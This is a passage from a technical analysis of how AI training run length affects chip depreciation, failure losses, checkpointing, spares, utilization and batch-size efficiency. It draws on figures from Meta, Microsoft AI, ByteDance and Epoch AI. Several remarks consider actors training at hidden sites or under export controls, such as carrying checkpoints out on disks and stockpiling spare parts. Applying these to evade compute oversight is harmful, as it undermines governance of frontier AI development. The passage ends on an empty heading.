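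Comparing old and new chips on the same day removes some of this effect. In September a B200 rented for $6.75 an hour and did the work of about 2.5 H100s, so one H100's worth of work cost $2.70 an hour on a B200. Renting an actual H100 cost $3.28. Renters were paying more per operation for the older, less efficient chip, which makes sense mainly if they could not get enough B200s or had jobs too small to fill one.

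The shortage did not raise the price of every chip. In Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, the median advertised price of chips released from 2020 to 2023 rose from $1.35 to $1.60 an hour between October 2024 and November 2026, while that of older chips fell from $1.77 to $1.06. These figures are only a rough guide because the mix of chips on offer changed over that period.

A long contract is better evidence of a chip's useful life than a monthly price, because the customer commits to years of use. 박 (2026), in *‘2~3년이면 끝’이라던 GPU…6년 된 엔비디아 A100, 2029년까지 돈 번다*, reports that CoreWeave has signed new contracts for A100s that run until 2029, nine years after the chip's release. That is hard to reconcile with a useful life of two or three years. The contracts don't show that the chips have kept most of their value, since a customer might rent an old chip for years at a low price.

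An operator starting a two-year run needs to know what its chips will be worth when the run ends, but prices during a shortage are poor evidence of that. If supply catches up with demand, the H100's price could quickly fall to the value the formula predicts.

### What a run costs in lost value

The table uses the amortization formula to calculate the cost of each of the four versions of the example 5×10²⁵ FLOP run. It uses the rounded figure of 72% a year and assumes $40,000 per chip, including the chip's share of the server and network.

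| Length of run | Chips | Purchase price | Value left at the end | Value lost, in new chips | Value lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 16,000 | $640 million | 92% | 1,260 | $50 million |
| 6 months | 8,000 | $320 million | 85% | 1,210 | $48 million |
| 12 months | 4,000 | $160 million | 72% | 1,120 | $45 million |
| 24 months | 2,000 | $80 million | 52% | 960 | $39 million |

The 12-month run costs slightly less in lost chip value than the 3-month run and needs a quarter of the capital at the start. The loss is smaller because a chip loses the most dollars when it is new, and the longer run does part of its work on chips that are already cheap. If chips lose value slowly at first and faster later, as in the *DumpsterCluster* data, this small advantage shrinks or reverses.

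The dispute over chips' useful lives hardly affects the choice of run length. With straight-line depreciation, every run in the table costs the equivalent of 667 new chips if the assumed life is six years, or 1,333 if it is three. Interest hardly affects the choice either, because borrowing $640 million for three months costs about as much as borrowing $160 million for a year.

Staff costs, which the formula leaves out, do rise with time. Cottier and colleagues use a median of $330,000 per researcher or engineer per year. If a run needs a team of 20 throughout, 21 extra months would cost almost $12 million, about as much as the 24-month run saves on chips.

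All of this assumes that the owner can resell or reuse the chips afterwards, as a company with many projects can. An actor that is hiding its site, or that needs the chips only once, may not be able to. It then loses the whole purchase price, which is $640 million for the short run and $80 million for the longest, so a longer run is far cheaper for it.

### Opportunity cost for a frontier developer

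For a developer racing its rivals, the lost value of the chips usually matters much less than the cost of a later release. Zhang and colleagues showed how expensive a delay can be by tracking weekly sales on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can easily switch between AI models. A typical frontier model lost half of its share of revenue within 12 weeks of its launch period and about 96% within a year. Newer models from rival companies took about four fifths of the lost share.

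A developer that trains for 12 months instead of 3 releases the same model nine months later. If the late model starts with the market share that an on-time release would have fallen to by then, it starts with roughly a tenth of the share it would have had at an on-time launch. This is an extrapolation, but it follows from Zhang and colleagues' explanation that a model's share depends on how it compares with the alternatives available at the time.

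The true loss is probably smaller for most developers. The market was growing quickly, so revenue fell more slowly than market share. OpenRouter's customers are also unusually willing to switch, and the data exclude ChatGPT-style consumer products and large business contracts. A model's share halved in nine weeks in programming and in seven months in role-play, but did not decline in translation.

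While a cluster is training one model, it cannot run experiments or serve customers. A company could have rented out the example run's 35 million chip-hours for about $96 million at October's transaction price. A longer run takes no more computing away from other work, though, because it occupies a smaller part of the fleet.

How much a long run disrupts research depends on the size of the company's fleet. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that final runs took up 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research computing in 2024, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. At OpenAI's ratio, a company could do a year's final training by using its whole research fleet for five weeks, or a tenth of it all year. The second option would leave most researchers undisturbed. At a company with only one cluster, a 12-month run would occupy all of it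 and stop experiments for a year.

A long run also delays what developers and investors can learn. In the time one 12-month run takes, the same cluster could do four 3-month runs, each with a quarter of the compute, and developers could correct mistakes from one run in the next. In an essay on lead times (the time between planning an AI project and deploying its results), Epoch AI argues that investors prefer to expand computing in steps, checking the returns on each product before paying for the next. A 12-month run delays that check by nine months compared with a 3-month run.

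One argument for smaller clusters in the same essay is that they take less time to set up. Epoch AI's best guess is that each tenfold increase in a company's computing power adds about a year to lead times. If that applied to a single cluster, a 4,000-chip cluster would be ready about seven months before a 16,000-chip one, and its 12-month run would finish only about two months after the larger cluster's 3-month run.

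This advantage probably disappears at the scale of the example. Epoch AI estimates that buying chips takes about half a year for any purchase between $30 million and $1 billion, a range that covers all four runs. The difference appears at the frontier, where a cluster costing several billion dollars may need a new data center that takes one to two years to build, while a smaller cluster might fit into an existing building. Lead times also depend on how urgently the company wants the cluster. xAI, for example, finished the first stage of Colossus in 122 days.

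### What remains for a fixed-capability actor

An actor who wants a particular capability for its own use loses no customers by finishing late. As Zhang and colleagues note, a trained model does not wear out, and one from 2024 works exactly as well today as it did on release. Its commercial value falls because rivals improve. If the actor needs the model for a task whose difficulty stays the same, a delay only means going without the model for longer. If the task is to compete with others who also have AI, such as defending a network against AI-assisted attacks, the actor is still partly in a race.

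The rent an actor could have earned on its chips counts as a cost only if it is able to rent them out. For an actor at a secret site, or one bound by export rules, the alternative to training may be to leave the chips idle. It still pays for electricity and staff, and its chips still lose value.

Experiments may be a follower's largest remaining cost. According to Denain and Wu, a follower can avoid them by reading publications, picking up rumors, training on the outputs of leading models, or studying how those models behave. Cottier and colleagues estimate that developing a model takes between 1.2 and 4 times as much compute as its final run, with a median of 2.2. At the median, the 24-month run would become a 4.4-year project for an actor without a recipe. At MiniMax's ratio of research spending to final training, the project would take almost 9 years, and at OpenAI's about 21.

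The longer figures are too pessimistic for a single model, because those companies' research budgets also pay for other models and for general research. They also measure spending, and experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs. But even at the median of 2.2, an actor without a recipe would need more than twice as many chips to finish within two years.

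## Failure logs from clusters of different sizes

A two-year run lasts eight times as long as a three-month run but uses one eighth as many chips, so both take the same number of chip-hours. If chips fail at a constant rate, the expected number of failures depends only on chip-hours. Meta had about one failure per 50,000 chip-hours while training Llama 3. At that rate, the example run of 35 million chip-hours would have about 700 failures, whether it took three months or two years.

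A failure wastes more chip time on a larger cluster, because it usually stops all the chips until the job restarts. If a restart takes ten minutes, 700 restarts take about 117 hours on either cluster. That is 5.3% of a three-month run but 0.7% of a two-year run.

### How much time failures cost

An operator also loses time by saving checkpoints and by repeating the work done since the last one. Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won’t limit AI scaling* gives a formula for these two losses. Suppose the job pauses for a time c to save each checkpoint and trains for a time t between checkpoints. Saving then costs a share c/t of the training time. If each of N chips fails r times per hour, the cluster fails N × r times per hour. On average, a failure comes halfway between two checkpoints and wastes t/2 of work. Adding a restart time R for each failure gives

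lost share = c/t + N × r × t/2 + N × r × R

More frequent checkpoints increase the time spent saving and reduce the work that has to be repeated. Setting the derivative with respect to t to zero gives the best interval:

t = √(2c / (N × r))

At this interval, saving and repeated work take the same amount of time, and together they add up to √(2 × c × N × r). This total grows with the square root of the number of chips, while the time lost to restarts grows in direct proportion to the number of chips.

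For Llama 3.1 405B, Epoch AI puts c at about 2.5 seconds, the time needed to write the model's parameters and the optimizer's working values to storage at 2 terabytes per second. The table uses this value and one failure per 50,000 chip-hours. The last three columns give the extra time as a share of the time spent training.

| Chips | Time between failures | Best checkpoint interval | Checkpoints and repeated work | Restarts of 10 minutes | Restarts of 1 hour |
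|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 3.1 hours | 4 minutes | 2.1% | 5.5% | 33% |
| 8,192 | 6.1 hours | 5 minutes | 1.5% | 2.7% | 16% |
| 4,096 | 12 hours | 8 minutes | 1.0% | 1.4% | 8.2% |
| 2,048 | 24 hours | 11 minutes | 0.7% | 0.7% | 4.1% |

If each restart takes ten minutes, reducing the cluster from 16,384 chips to 2,048 cuts the total loss from 7.6% to 1.4%. To finish the example run on schedule despite failures, an operator would need about 17,200 chips for three months or 2,030 for two years. The longer run therefore shrinks the cluster by a factor of 8.5 instead of 8.

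A small site can easily lose this advantage. If restarts take 80 minutes, perhaps because no engineer is on duty at night, a 2,048-chip cluster loses the same 5.5% of its time to them as a 16,384-chip cluster with ten-minute restarts. Slow storage has a similar effect. The checkpoint is the same size on either cluster, so storage one eighth as fast takes eight times as long to save it. The best interval between checkpoints rises to about half an hour, and checkpoints and repeated work again take up 2.1% of the time.

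A small cluster, however, loses less time to poor settings. In *Even the fastest AI clusters can be held back*, the release engineer Vashishtha (2026) gives the example of a job that fails every three hours, saves a checkpoint every 30 minutes and needs 15 minutes to recover. Each failure wastes half an hour on average, so the job loses a sixth of its time. With the same settings, a cluster one eighth the size would fail once a day and lose about 2%.

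### Measured failure rates

Meta recorded failures on two research clusters over 11 months and about 150 million A100-hours of jobs. Jobs on 8 GPUs averaged 47.7 days before a hardware failure, and jobs on 1,024 GPUs averaged 7.9 hours. Meta projected an average of 1.8 hours for jobs on 16,384 GPUs.

If failures depended only on chip-hours, the time to failure multiplied by the number of chips would be the same for every cluster size. The two measured values are close, at 9,200 and 8,100 chip-hours per failure, but the projection implies 29,500. Meta calculated the projection from the combined failures and running time of all jobs on more than 128 GPUs, rather than by extending the line through the measured values. Extending the 1,024-GPU value would give a failure every half hour at 16,384 GPUs.

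Meta later recorded interruptions at that size while training Llama 3. According to Vashishtha, there were 466 interruptions in 54 days on about 16,000 H100s, and 419 of them were unexpected. That is one unexpected interruption every 3.1 hours, which is less frequent than projected, although the cluster used newer chips and ran a single job. Confirmed or suspected hardware problems caused about 78% of the unexpected interruptions. Tom's Hardware's *Faulty Nvidia H100 GPUs and HBM3 memory caused half of failures* attributes half of them to the GPUs or their built-in memory.

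More recently, *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026) reported an average of about 47,000 GPU-hours between interruptions while Meta trained its Muse Wonder models at Prometheus, its data center in Ohio. Firmware fixes and other changes later raised the average to more than 54,000.

| Log | Chips in the job | Time between failures | Chip-hours per failure | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
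| Meta research clusters | 8 A100s | 47.7 days | 9,200 | measured |
| Meta research clusters | 1,024 A100s | 7.9 hours | 8,100 | measured |
| Meta research clusters | 16,384 A100s | 1.8 hours | 29,500 | projected |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 16,384 H100s | 3.1 hours | 51,000 | measured, unexpected stops only |
| Muse Wonder | not stated | not stated | 47,000 | measured |
| Prometheus, later in 2026 | not stated | not stated | over 54,000 | measured |

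The logs record different things. A research cluster runs many experimental jobs, and an "interruption" at Prometheus can be almost any fault that sends a job back to a checkpoint. Still, the sixfold range suggests that the failure rate depends heavily on the cluster.

Unreliable hardware makes a small cluster more attractive. At one failure per 8,100 chip-hours, the example run would have about 4,300 failures instead of 700. A 16,000-chip cluster would fail every half hour, and ten-minute restarts would add 33% to its training time, compared with 4% on 2,000 chips.

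New clusters can have far higher interruption rates than any in the table. Prometheus initially had about 1,000 interruptions a day for every 8,000 GPUs, according to ServerNews' *Десятки тысяч ускорителей NVIDIA простаивают в суперкластере Meta, ожидая отказа рабочих чипов* (2026). That is one every 86 seconds, or one per 192 GPU-hours. A year later Meta had reduced the number to about 11 a day, and its target is two. Eleven a day is still one per 17,000 GPU-hours, well above the rate of one per 47,000 that Lee and colleagues report, so the two figures probably cover different periods or kinds of fault.

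All new hardware goes through some version of this early period. If it lasts two months, it could ruin the schedule of a three-month run, but it would be a small part of a two-year run.

### Where the lost time goes

Goodput also reflects losses that the failure formula leaves out. Microsoft AI breaks down the 51 hours that MAI-Base-1 lost during its run on 8,192 GB200 chips:

| Cause | Hours | Share of the 510-hour run |
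|---|---|---|
| Chips training more slowly than usual | 18 | 3.5% |
| Job not training at all | 14 | 2.7% |
| Repeated work after failures | 6.5 | 1.3% |
| Everything else | 12.5 | 2.5% |

(Microsoft AI describes the repeated work as 15% of the lost time, but 6.5 of 51 hours is 13%.)

The formula also gives 2.7% for ten-minute restarts on 8,192 chips. The exact match is partly luck, since GB200s may not fail as often as Llama 3's H100s did, but it suggests that the formula estimates losses at about the right size. The formula leaves out the largest loss, slow training, which Microsoft AI attributes to checkpointing, network problems, memory pressure and changes in hardware health.

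Microsoft AI kept restarts short by having standby processes ready to take over within the running job, so it didn't have to set the job up again from scratch. It also shortened the pause in training for each checkpoint. The chips copy the training state to the servers' ordinary memory and then resume training while a separate process writes the copy to storage, so c in the formula includes only the brief first copy.

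ByteDance uses ByteRobust to detect faults and restart jobs. During a three-month run on 9,600 GPUs, the job made progress 97% of the time. The formula gives about 95% for a cluster of this size with ten-minute restarts, so ByteDance's restarts were probably faster or its failures rarer. The 97% doesn't account for how fast the job ran, so it is a more generous measure than Microsoft AI's 90%.

For Muse Wonder, Lee and colleagues report goodput of more than 85% in pretraining and more than 90% in reinforcement learning. Llama 3 reached 90% on 16,384 chips and Beam reached 77%, so goodput doesn't fall steadily as clusters grow in these reports. Differences in hardware, definitions and engineering probably hide the effect of size. An operator with a small cluster can't count on the 98% goodput that the arithmetic allows, especially without the kind of engineers who keep the large clusters running.

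### Spare chips

A restart can take ten minutes only if a working replacement is available, so operators keep some chips idle. In October 2026 The Register, relayed by ServerNews, used Meta's own account of Prometheus to report that more than 11% of the site's accelerators had failed or were waiting for another chip to fail. That percentage mostly reflects Meta's decision to use 64 chips in each group of 72 and hold the other 8 (11.1%) in reserve, rather than breakage.

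The reserve is large because of how Nvidia's newer systems connect chips. All 72 chips in a GB200 rack exchange data over very fast links and work almost as a single processor. A replacement chip in another rack would lack those links to the rest, so each rack needs its own spares. Microsoft AI also used 64 of 72 chips per rack for MAI-Base-1 and kept racks with fewer than 16 healthy servers out of large runs.

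Ordinary eight-chip servers need a much smaller reserve because any spare can replace any failed server. Epoch AI considers a cluster of a million GPUs in 125,000 such servers, with 20 server failures an hour. If replacing a server takes a day, 480 spares, or about 0.4% of the cluster, are enough on average.

A small cluster needs to keep a somewhat larger share of its servers as spares, because the number out of service varies more relative to the cluster's size. At one failure per 50,000 chip-hours and a one-day replacement time, a cluster of 2,048 chips has about one of its 256 servers out of service on average. To have enough spares 99% of the time, it needs four, or 1.6% of the cluster. A cluster of 16,384 chips needs 15, or 0.7%. These figures assume that failures are independent and that each one takes out a whole server.

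Spare chips add slightly to the footprint. The 24-month run needs about 800 B200s, which fill 13 racks with 64 working chips per rack, instead of 11 or 12 without spares. Idle chips use little power compared with working ones, so the power connection grows proportionally less than the number of racks.

An operator with H100s also avoids some of the faults that come with larger groups of chips. According to ServerNews, Meta found it particularly difficult to make 72 chips work as one unit. Prometheus has more than 600,000 of the fast connections this requires, and even a small loss of signal quality forces them to reset often. Meta now monitors the connections continuously and stress-tests systems before using them for training. Servers with eight H100s have fewer and shorter connections.

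### Failures and the largest clusters

Epoch AI argues that failures won't make very large clusters unworkable. If they did, even a developer in a race would have to train for longer on fewer chips. Failures become more frequent as a cluster grows. If saving a checkpoint takes 2.5 seconds and there is one failure per 50,000 chip-hours, a cluster would need about 70 million GPUs before it failed as often as it could save a checkpoint.

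Faster checkpoints raise the limit. Each GPU can save copies of its training state in the memory of other GPUs instead of in storage, and the servers holding those copies are very unlikely to all fail at once. Google DeepMind described a similar method for its Gemini models. Epoch AI estimates that sending four copies would take 0.32 seconds, which would raise the limit to about 560 million GPUs.

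A cluster that large would train a much larger model than Llama 3, with larger checkpoints. But under the usual scaling rule, a model's size grows only with the square root of the compute, and a bigger cluster has more network capacity for saving checkpoints. Epoch AI puts the limit at 94 billion GPUs even assuming that network capacity also grows only with the square root of the number of chips.

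These limits ignore restart time, which becomes a problem at much smaller cluster sizes. A cluster of a million GPUs would have a failure every three minutes, and Epoch AI estimates that reloading Llama 3 from storage takes about five minutes, so the cluster would hardly ever train. The argument therefore depends on restoring the model from other chips' memory and having spare servers already running.

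Another solution is to limit how many chips each failure stops. ServerNews reports that Meta trains several copies of the model side by side at Prometheus, each on its own share of the data. When a chip fails, only the copy that uses it has to repeat the step, and the others continue. This weakens the assumption that every failure stops the whole cluster, and reduces the advantage of a small cluster.

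Epoch AI's conclusion seems right for the foreseeable future, since the largest clusters still have far fewer than 70 million GPUs. A racing developer therefore has little reason to choose a longer run to improve reliability. Better recovery systems take engineering work, but the time lost to a run eight times as long would be a far greater burden.

### Power cuts, fires and other site failures

Some risks, such as power cuts, fires, earthquakes and hurricanes, depend on how long a site operates, however many chips it has. Epoch AI's model leaves these out. Suppose a site has an average of one serious outage a year and needs three days to recover from each. A three-month run then has a 22% chance of at least one outage, and a two-year run has an 86% chance. The expected loss is 0.8% of the schedule for both runs, because expected downtime grows in proportion to the length of the run.

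However, a longer run is more likely to be under way when a disaster destroys the site, and there is more work to lose. The operator can protect completed training by storing checkpoints elsewhere. At the 12 bytes per parameter that Epoch AI assumes, a checkpoint of the 450-billion-parameter model takes up about 5.4 terabytes, which an ordinary one-gigabit connection could transfer in 12 hours. An operator that wants to hide its site could carry the checkpoints out on disks instead.

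The chips are harder to protect. If a fire destroyed 2,000 H100s after 18 months, the operator would need 2,000 more for the remaining six months, or fewer for longer. A company with other data centers could continue almost immediately, but an actor with a single secret site might not be able to continue at all.

### Silent data corruption

A faulty chip sometimes produces wrong results without reporting an error, which engineers call silent data corruption. Meta's paper on Llama 3 attributes six of the 419 unexpected interruptions to it. That is about one case per 3.5 million chip-hours, so the example run would have around ten, whatever its length.

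Those are only the cases that Meta found. An undetected error can stay in the model's parameters and pass into every later checkpoint, so restarting from the latest one doesn't remove it. The operator has to go back to a checkpoint from before the error and repeat the training since then. An operator that discovers the error after a week loses a week of training on either cluster, which is 8% of a three-month run and 1% of a two-year run.

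However, the problem may take longer to detect on a small cluster. Some errors become visible only when the model's progress departs from the expected curve, which may take thousands of training steps. If Llama 3 takes 6 seconds per step on 16,384 chips, it should take about 48 seconds on 2,048 chips. An error that needs 10,000 steps to become visible would then take 17 hours to appear on the large cluster and more than five days on the small one. Both clusters would lose the same share of the whole run, so slow detection removes the small cluster's advantage but doesn't make it worse than the large one.

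Much of the protection against faulty hardware comes before training. Microsoft AI tests every new or repaired server under sustained load, first alone and then with the other servers in its rack, to keep chips that might corrupt data out of the run. Requiring repaired servers to pass these tests again stops the same unreliable machine from repeatedly entering a large job.

Microsoft AI also made training deterministic, so the same calculation on the same setup always gives exactly the same result. After a restart, its engineers can compare the repeated steps with the originals, and any difference indicates a fault. This slows training somewhat, because certain faster methods of combining numbers don't always add them in the same order. The lost time would add up over a two-year run, but an operator with few engineers might still prefer it to searching for an unexplained error months later.

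### Software and firmware changes

Software bugs can stop a small cluster as easily as a large one, and a longer run leaves more time for them to occur. It also requires more updates. Meta had 47 planned interruptions in 54 days of Llama 3 training, almost one a day. At the same rate, a three-month run would have about 80, and a two-year run about 635, nearly as many as the run's 700 unexpected failures. With ten-minute restarts, the planned stops would take up about 0.6% of either run.

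The work behind these stops could burden a small operator more than the lost time. Meta (2024) describes more than 30 maintenance operations and 50 different components that it updates on its AI training machines, and it carries out thousands of disruptive tasks a day across its fleet. Machines working on one job also need to stay consistent with each other, which makes faults easier to trace. A site with 250 servers has far fewer machines to update, but it may have nearly as many kinds of component, and it needs people who understand them.

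Updates can also cause faults that ordinary tests miss. Vashishtha describes a firmware update that lowered each accelerator's power limit to keep a full rack within its power budget. Every component passed its own tests, but a standard training benchmark ran 5% slower. The engineers caught the problem before release and shipped the previous version instead, losing three days. If such a slowdown were present from the start of a run and nobody noticed, it would add less than five days to a three-month run and about five weeks to a two-year one.

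An operator could avoid this by freezing its software when training begins, but it would then also miss fixes like those that made interruptions at Prometheus rarer. Some faults appear only after hours of sustained work on hundreds of chips, so the initial version probably contains some. Vashishtha's team tests each release for several days on separate machines and then installs it gradually over two weeks. A small operator could similarly update a few spare servers first and install only the fixes it needs.

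### Wear and replacement parts

These calculations assume that chips fail at the same rate throughout the run, but failures are more common at first, when manufacturing and installation faults show up. Epoch AI takes its rate from Llama 3 because Meta's cluster was probably past that stage. The rate may rise again as equipment ages, but none of the logs above follows a single training job for two years.

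Even a large increase in the failure rate would add little downtime. If the rate doubled in the second year, the 24-month run would have about 1,050 failures instead of 700, and ten-minute restarts would take 1.0% of its training time instead of 0.7%. The average rate would have to rise eightfold before restarts took as large a share of the 24-month run as they do of the three-month run.

Running out of parts is a greater danger. Most failures need only a restart or a repair, but some chips have to be replaced. At the American research cluster's replacement rate of 1% a year, the example run would use up about 40 chips with either cluster, since 16,000 chips for three months and 2,000 chips for two years both come to 4,000 chip-years. Those 40 chips are 0.25% of the large cluster and 2% of the small one.

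If the operator cannot replace dead chips, it may lose much more than 2% of its capacity. Forty dead chips in 40 different eight-chip servers could put 16% of the small cluster out of use, unless technicians moved working chips between servers. Buying 40 extra chips at the start would avoid this for about $1.6 million, at $40,000 each. GPUs and their memory caused only half of Llama 3's unexpected failures, so the operator would also need to stock network cards, cables and power supplies. An actor under export controls would be safest buying all of these before the run begins.

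## Utilization measured as clusters grow

Even when nothing breaks, a chip in a large cluster spends part of its time waiting for data from other chips. The chip-hour estimates so far assume 40% utilization whether the cluster has 2,000 chips or 16,000. In practice utilization tends to fall as clusters grow, so a longer run on fewer chips should need somewhat fewer chip-hours.

### Why chips wait

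Engineers divide the work of training in three main ways, and most large runs combine them.

In data parallelism, several groups of chips each hold a copy of the model and process their own share of the batch. At the end of a step, the groups average the changes they have calculated so that the copies stay identical. According to Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, each copy has to receive about two numbers per parameter at every step, however small its share of the batch. Its arithmetic, at 6 FLOP per parameter per token, does depend on that share:

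FLOP per number received ≈ 3 × tokens in the batch ÷ number of copies

If an operator doubles the number of model copies and keeps the same batch size, each copy does half as much arithmetic per step but exchanges as much data as before.

Tensor parallelism splits the matrix multiplications inside each layer across several chips. The chips have to combine their partial results before the next layer can start, so they exchange data many times in every training step. Developers usually keep these chips within one server, where the links are fastest.

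Pipeline parallelism gives each group of chips a different set of layers, like stations on an assembly line. The groups send each other relatively little data, but the later ones have nothing to do until the first results arrive. To shorten the wait, the software cuts each copy's share of the batch into m smaller pieces, called microbatches, and sends them through one after another. With P stages, the share of time a chip sits idle is

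(P − 1) ÷ (P − 1 + m)

With 8 stages and 32 microbatches, the idle share is 18%. If the operator quadruples the number of copies of the model without enlarging the batch, each copy gets only 8 microbatches, and the idle share rises to 47%. A schedule that gives each stage six separate sets of layers instead of one lowers these figures to 4% and 13%. A newer schedule removes the idle time, but it needs at least 2P − 1 microbatches for P stages, or 15 in this example.

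Chips can send data while they compute, so communication adds no time as long as the arithmetic takes at least as long. With a fixed batch size, adding chips to the cluster leaves each chip with less arithmetic to overlap with communication.

Chips also wait for slow machines. *MegaScale* (2024), a paper on ByteDance's training software, reports that some servers took about 10% longer than others to do the same calculations, and that removing them improved utilization by about 0.7%. Utilization also declined gradually during ByteDance's runs because small irregular delays, such as pauses to clear unused memory, put the chips increasingly out of step. The engineers fixed this by changing the code.

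### Controlled scaling tests

ByteDance trained a 175-billion-parameter model on different numbers of A100-generation chips, keeping the batch size fixed. It compared its own software with Megatron-LM, Nvidia's open-source alternative. The table gives the number of days each setup would need to train on 300 billion tokens, and the chip-hours calculated from those days.

| Software | Batch (sequences) | Chips | Utilization | Days | Chip-hours |
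|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MegaScale | 768 | 256 | 65.3% | 70.9 | 435,000 |
| MegaScale | 768 | 1,024 | 59.0% | 19.6 | 482,000 |
| MegaScale | 6,144 | 3,072 | 59.1% | 6.5 | 481,000 |
| MegaScale | 6,144 | 12,288 | 55.2% | 1.8 | 516,000 |
| Megatron-LM | 768 | 256 | 53.0% | 88.4 | 543,000 |
| Megatron-LM | 768 | 1,024 | 44.7% | 26.2 | 643,000 |
| Megatron-LM | 6,144 | 3,072 | 48.7% | 8.0 | 591,000 |
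| Megatron-LM | 6,144 | 12,288 | 41.2% | 2.4 | 699,000 |

Only comparisons between rows with the same software and batch size show the effect of cluster size. With four times as many chips, the same training took 7–11% more chip-hours on MegaScale and about 18% more on Megatron-LM. Batch size affects efficiency about as much as the number of chips does. With MegaScale, 1,024 chips on the small batch were no more efficient than 3,072 on the large one.

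Llama 3 shows a similar decline. Meta reached 43% utilization on 8,192 H100s and 41% on 16,384 with the same batch of 16 million tokens, so doubling the cluster increased the chip-hours needed for the same training by about 5%.

Fernandez, Wehrstedt and colleagues (2024) measured much larger losses in *Hardware Scaling Trends and Diminishing Returns in Large-Scale Distributed Training*, which covers models of up to 70 billion parameters trained on up to 2,048 H100s. In one test, they kept the work per chip constant, so the batch grew with the cluster. They used a common form of data parallelism that spreads the parameters over all the chips to save memory, so the chips must collect them again at every step. Up to 128 chips, this communication mostly overlapped with the arithmetic. Between 128 and 2,048 chips, the speed per chip fell by 37%. Power per chip fell by only 6%, so the energy used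 per token rose by about half.

Most of this loss was avoidable. Adding tensor parallelism on 2,048 chips raised speed by 53%, bringing speed per chip to within about 4% of the original 128-chip figure. In Patel and Nishball's tests, energy per token rose by only about 10% between 64 and 2,048 chips, which is probably closer to what a well-tuned run would lose.

With a fixed batch, the losses were harder to avoid. For a very small batch of 32 sequences, utilization fell from 40% on 16 chips to less than 15% on 256, even with the best arrangement that Fernandez and colleagues found. In more realistic tests with 7- and 70-billion-parameter models, going from 512 to 2,048 chips reduced utilization by more than 30%. That implies at least 43% more chip-hours, compared with 7–11% for ByteDance's MegaScale over the same fourfold increase. ByteDance used a larger model, software rewritten to overlap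 communication with computation, and slower chips, which are easier to keep busy.

### What stable utilization hides

Reported utilization changed little between 2021 and 2025. *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (Narayanan, Shoeybi and colleagues, 2021) reported 52% of peak speed for a trillion-parameter model on 3,072 chips. MegaScale reached 55% on four times as many chips in 2024, Llama 3 reached 38–43%, and Patel and Nishball measured about 54% on H100s in 2025. These figures differ by less than a factor of 1.5.

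But the chips changed a great deal over that period. When Fernandez and colleagues ran the same job on A100s and H100s, each with its best arrangement, utilization fell from 60% to 41%, although the H100 still did about 2.2 times as much useful work. An H100 computes about three times as fast as an A100, but its links to other chips in the same server are only 1.5 times as fast, and the network between servers is only twice as fast. Developers have therefore had to keep improving their software to hold utilization steady, and a small operator that runs old software on new chips may fall well below the usual range.

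Microsoft AI reports utilization of only about 20% for MAI-Base-1, which widens the spread in reported utilization to almost threefold. It measures utilization against the chips' 16-bit peak, although it does part of the arithmetic in 8-bit. The figure would be even lower against the 8-bit peak.

The figure is low partly because of the model's design. MAI-Base-1 is a mixture-of-experts model, in which some layers contain many separate subnetworks ("experts") and each token passes through only a few of them. This reduces the arithmetic but still leaves a lot of data to move. An earlier version of the model reached 22% on 4,096 chips. When Microsoft AI doubled the cluster and divided the model into more, smaller experts, utilization dropped to 16%, and software improvements then raised it to 20%. Because the cluster and the design changed together, the test doesn't show how much each affected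 utilization.

The change was still worthwhile, because Microsoft AI estimates that the original design would have needed 1.69 times as much compute to match the new one. Even after utilization fell from 22% to 20%, each chip-hour achieved about 1.5 times as much. In another comparison, a design with experts in every layer was about 6% less efficient than the chosen design when measured in FLOP, but 27% less efficient in training time. Utilization alone is therefore a poor guide to which of two runs uses its chips better.

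### Critical batch size

Operators can reduce the losses seen with a fixed batch by enlarging the batch along with the cluster, but only up to a point. Each training step uses the batch to estimate how to change the parameters. A larger batch makes the estimate more accurate, but eventually the extra accuracy hardly helps. The critical batch size is roughly where this happens.

McCandlish and colleagues, whose 2018 work Erdil and Schneider-Joseph build on, proposed a simple formula for a batch of B tokens and a critical batch size of B_crit:

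progress per step = maximum progress ÷ (1 + B_crit/B)

The number of steps S needed for a given result is inversely proportional to the progress per step, and the amount of data E is the number of steps multiplied by the batch:

S = S_min × (1 + B_crit/B)

E = E_min × (1 + B/B_crit)

S_min is the number of steps needed with an infinitely large batch, and E_min is the amount of data needed with a very small one. Multiplying the two excesses gives the relation between steps and data:

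(S/S_min − 1) × (E/E_min − 1) = 1

At the critical batch size, a run needs twice the minimum number of steps and twice the minimum amount of data. A larger batch saves steps, and therefore time, but uses more data and compute.

Estimates for large language models vary widely. McCandlish and colleagues found that the critical size grows as a model improves during training. From this, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph infer that it grows with roughly the sixth root of the compute budget. They also cite 2024 results from DeepSeek that suggest growth closer to the cube root, though many of DeepSeek's models trained on more data than the usual rule recommends. A tenfold larger budget would raise the critical size 1.5-fold on the first estimate and 2.1-fold on the second.

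Erdil and Schneider-Joseph use a batch of 4 million tokens, a quarter of Llama 3's, in their own calculations. The optimizer, the rule that turns each estimate into new parameter values, may also affect how large a batch can be. In ByteDance's tests with a 13-billion-parameter model, an optimizer called LAMB allowed a batch four times as large without worse results.

### Saving compute with a smaller batch

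Suppose the example run uses a batch of 16 million tokens on 16,000 chips. An operator with 2,000 chips can use a batch of 2 million tokens and still give each chip 1,000 per step. The smaller batch wastes less data, so the run needs fewer tokens to reach the same result. The size of this reduction depends on the critical batch size.

| Critical batch size | Data above the minimum, 16-million batch | Data above the minimum, 2-million batch | Chip-hours saved by the smaller batch |
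|---|---|---|---|
| 16 million tokens | 100% | 13% | 44% |
| 32 million | 50% | 6% | 29% |
| 64 million | 25% | 3% | 18% |
| 160 million | 10% | 1% | 8% |

If the critical batch size is 32 million, the smaller cluster needs 13.1 trillion tokens instead of 18.5 trillion, and 25 million chip-hours instead of 35 million. It takes 5.7 times as many steps and finishes in 17 months instead of 24. If the critical batch size were only 4 million, the large batch would waste most of the run's compute. This seems unlikely, since Meta used the large batch and presumably tested it carefully.

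The formula is an approximation that assumes the best learning rate for each batch size, so the real saving could be smaller. The operator also can't get both this saving and the full saving on communication. With the original batch, each chip has eight times as much arithmetic to overlap with communication as it would in the large cluster, but the smaller batch removes that advantage. An operator could also choose a batch size in between.

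### Runs that are too large for three months

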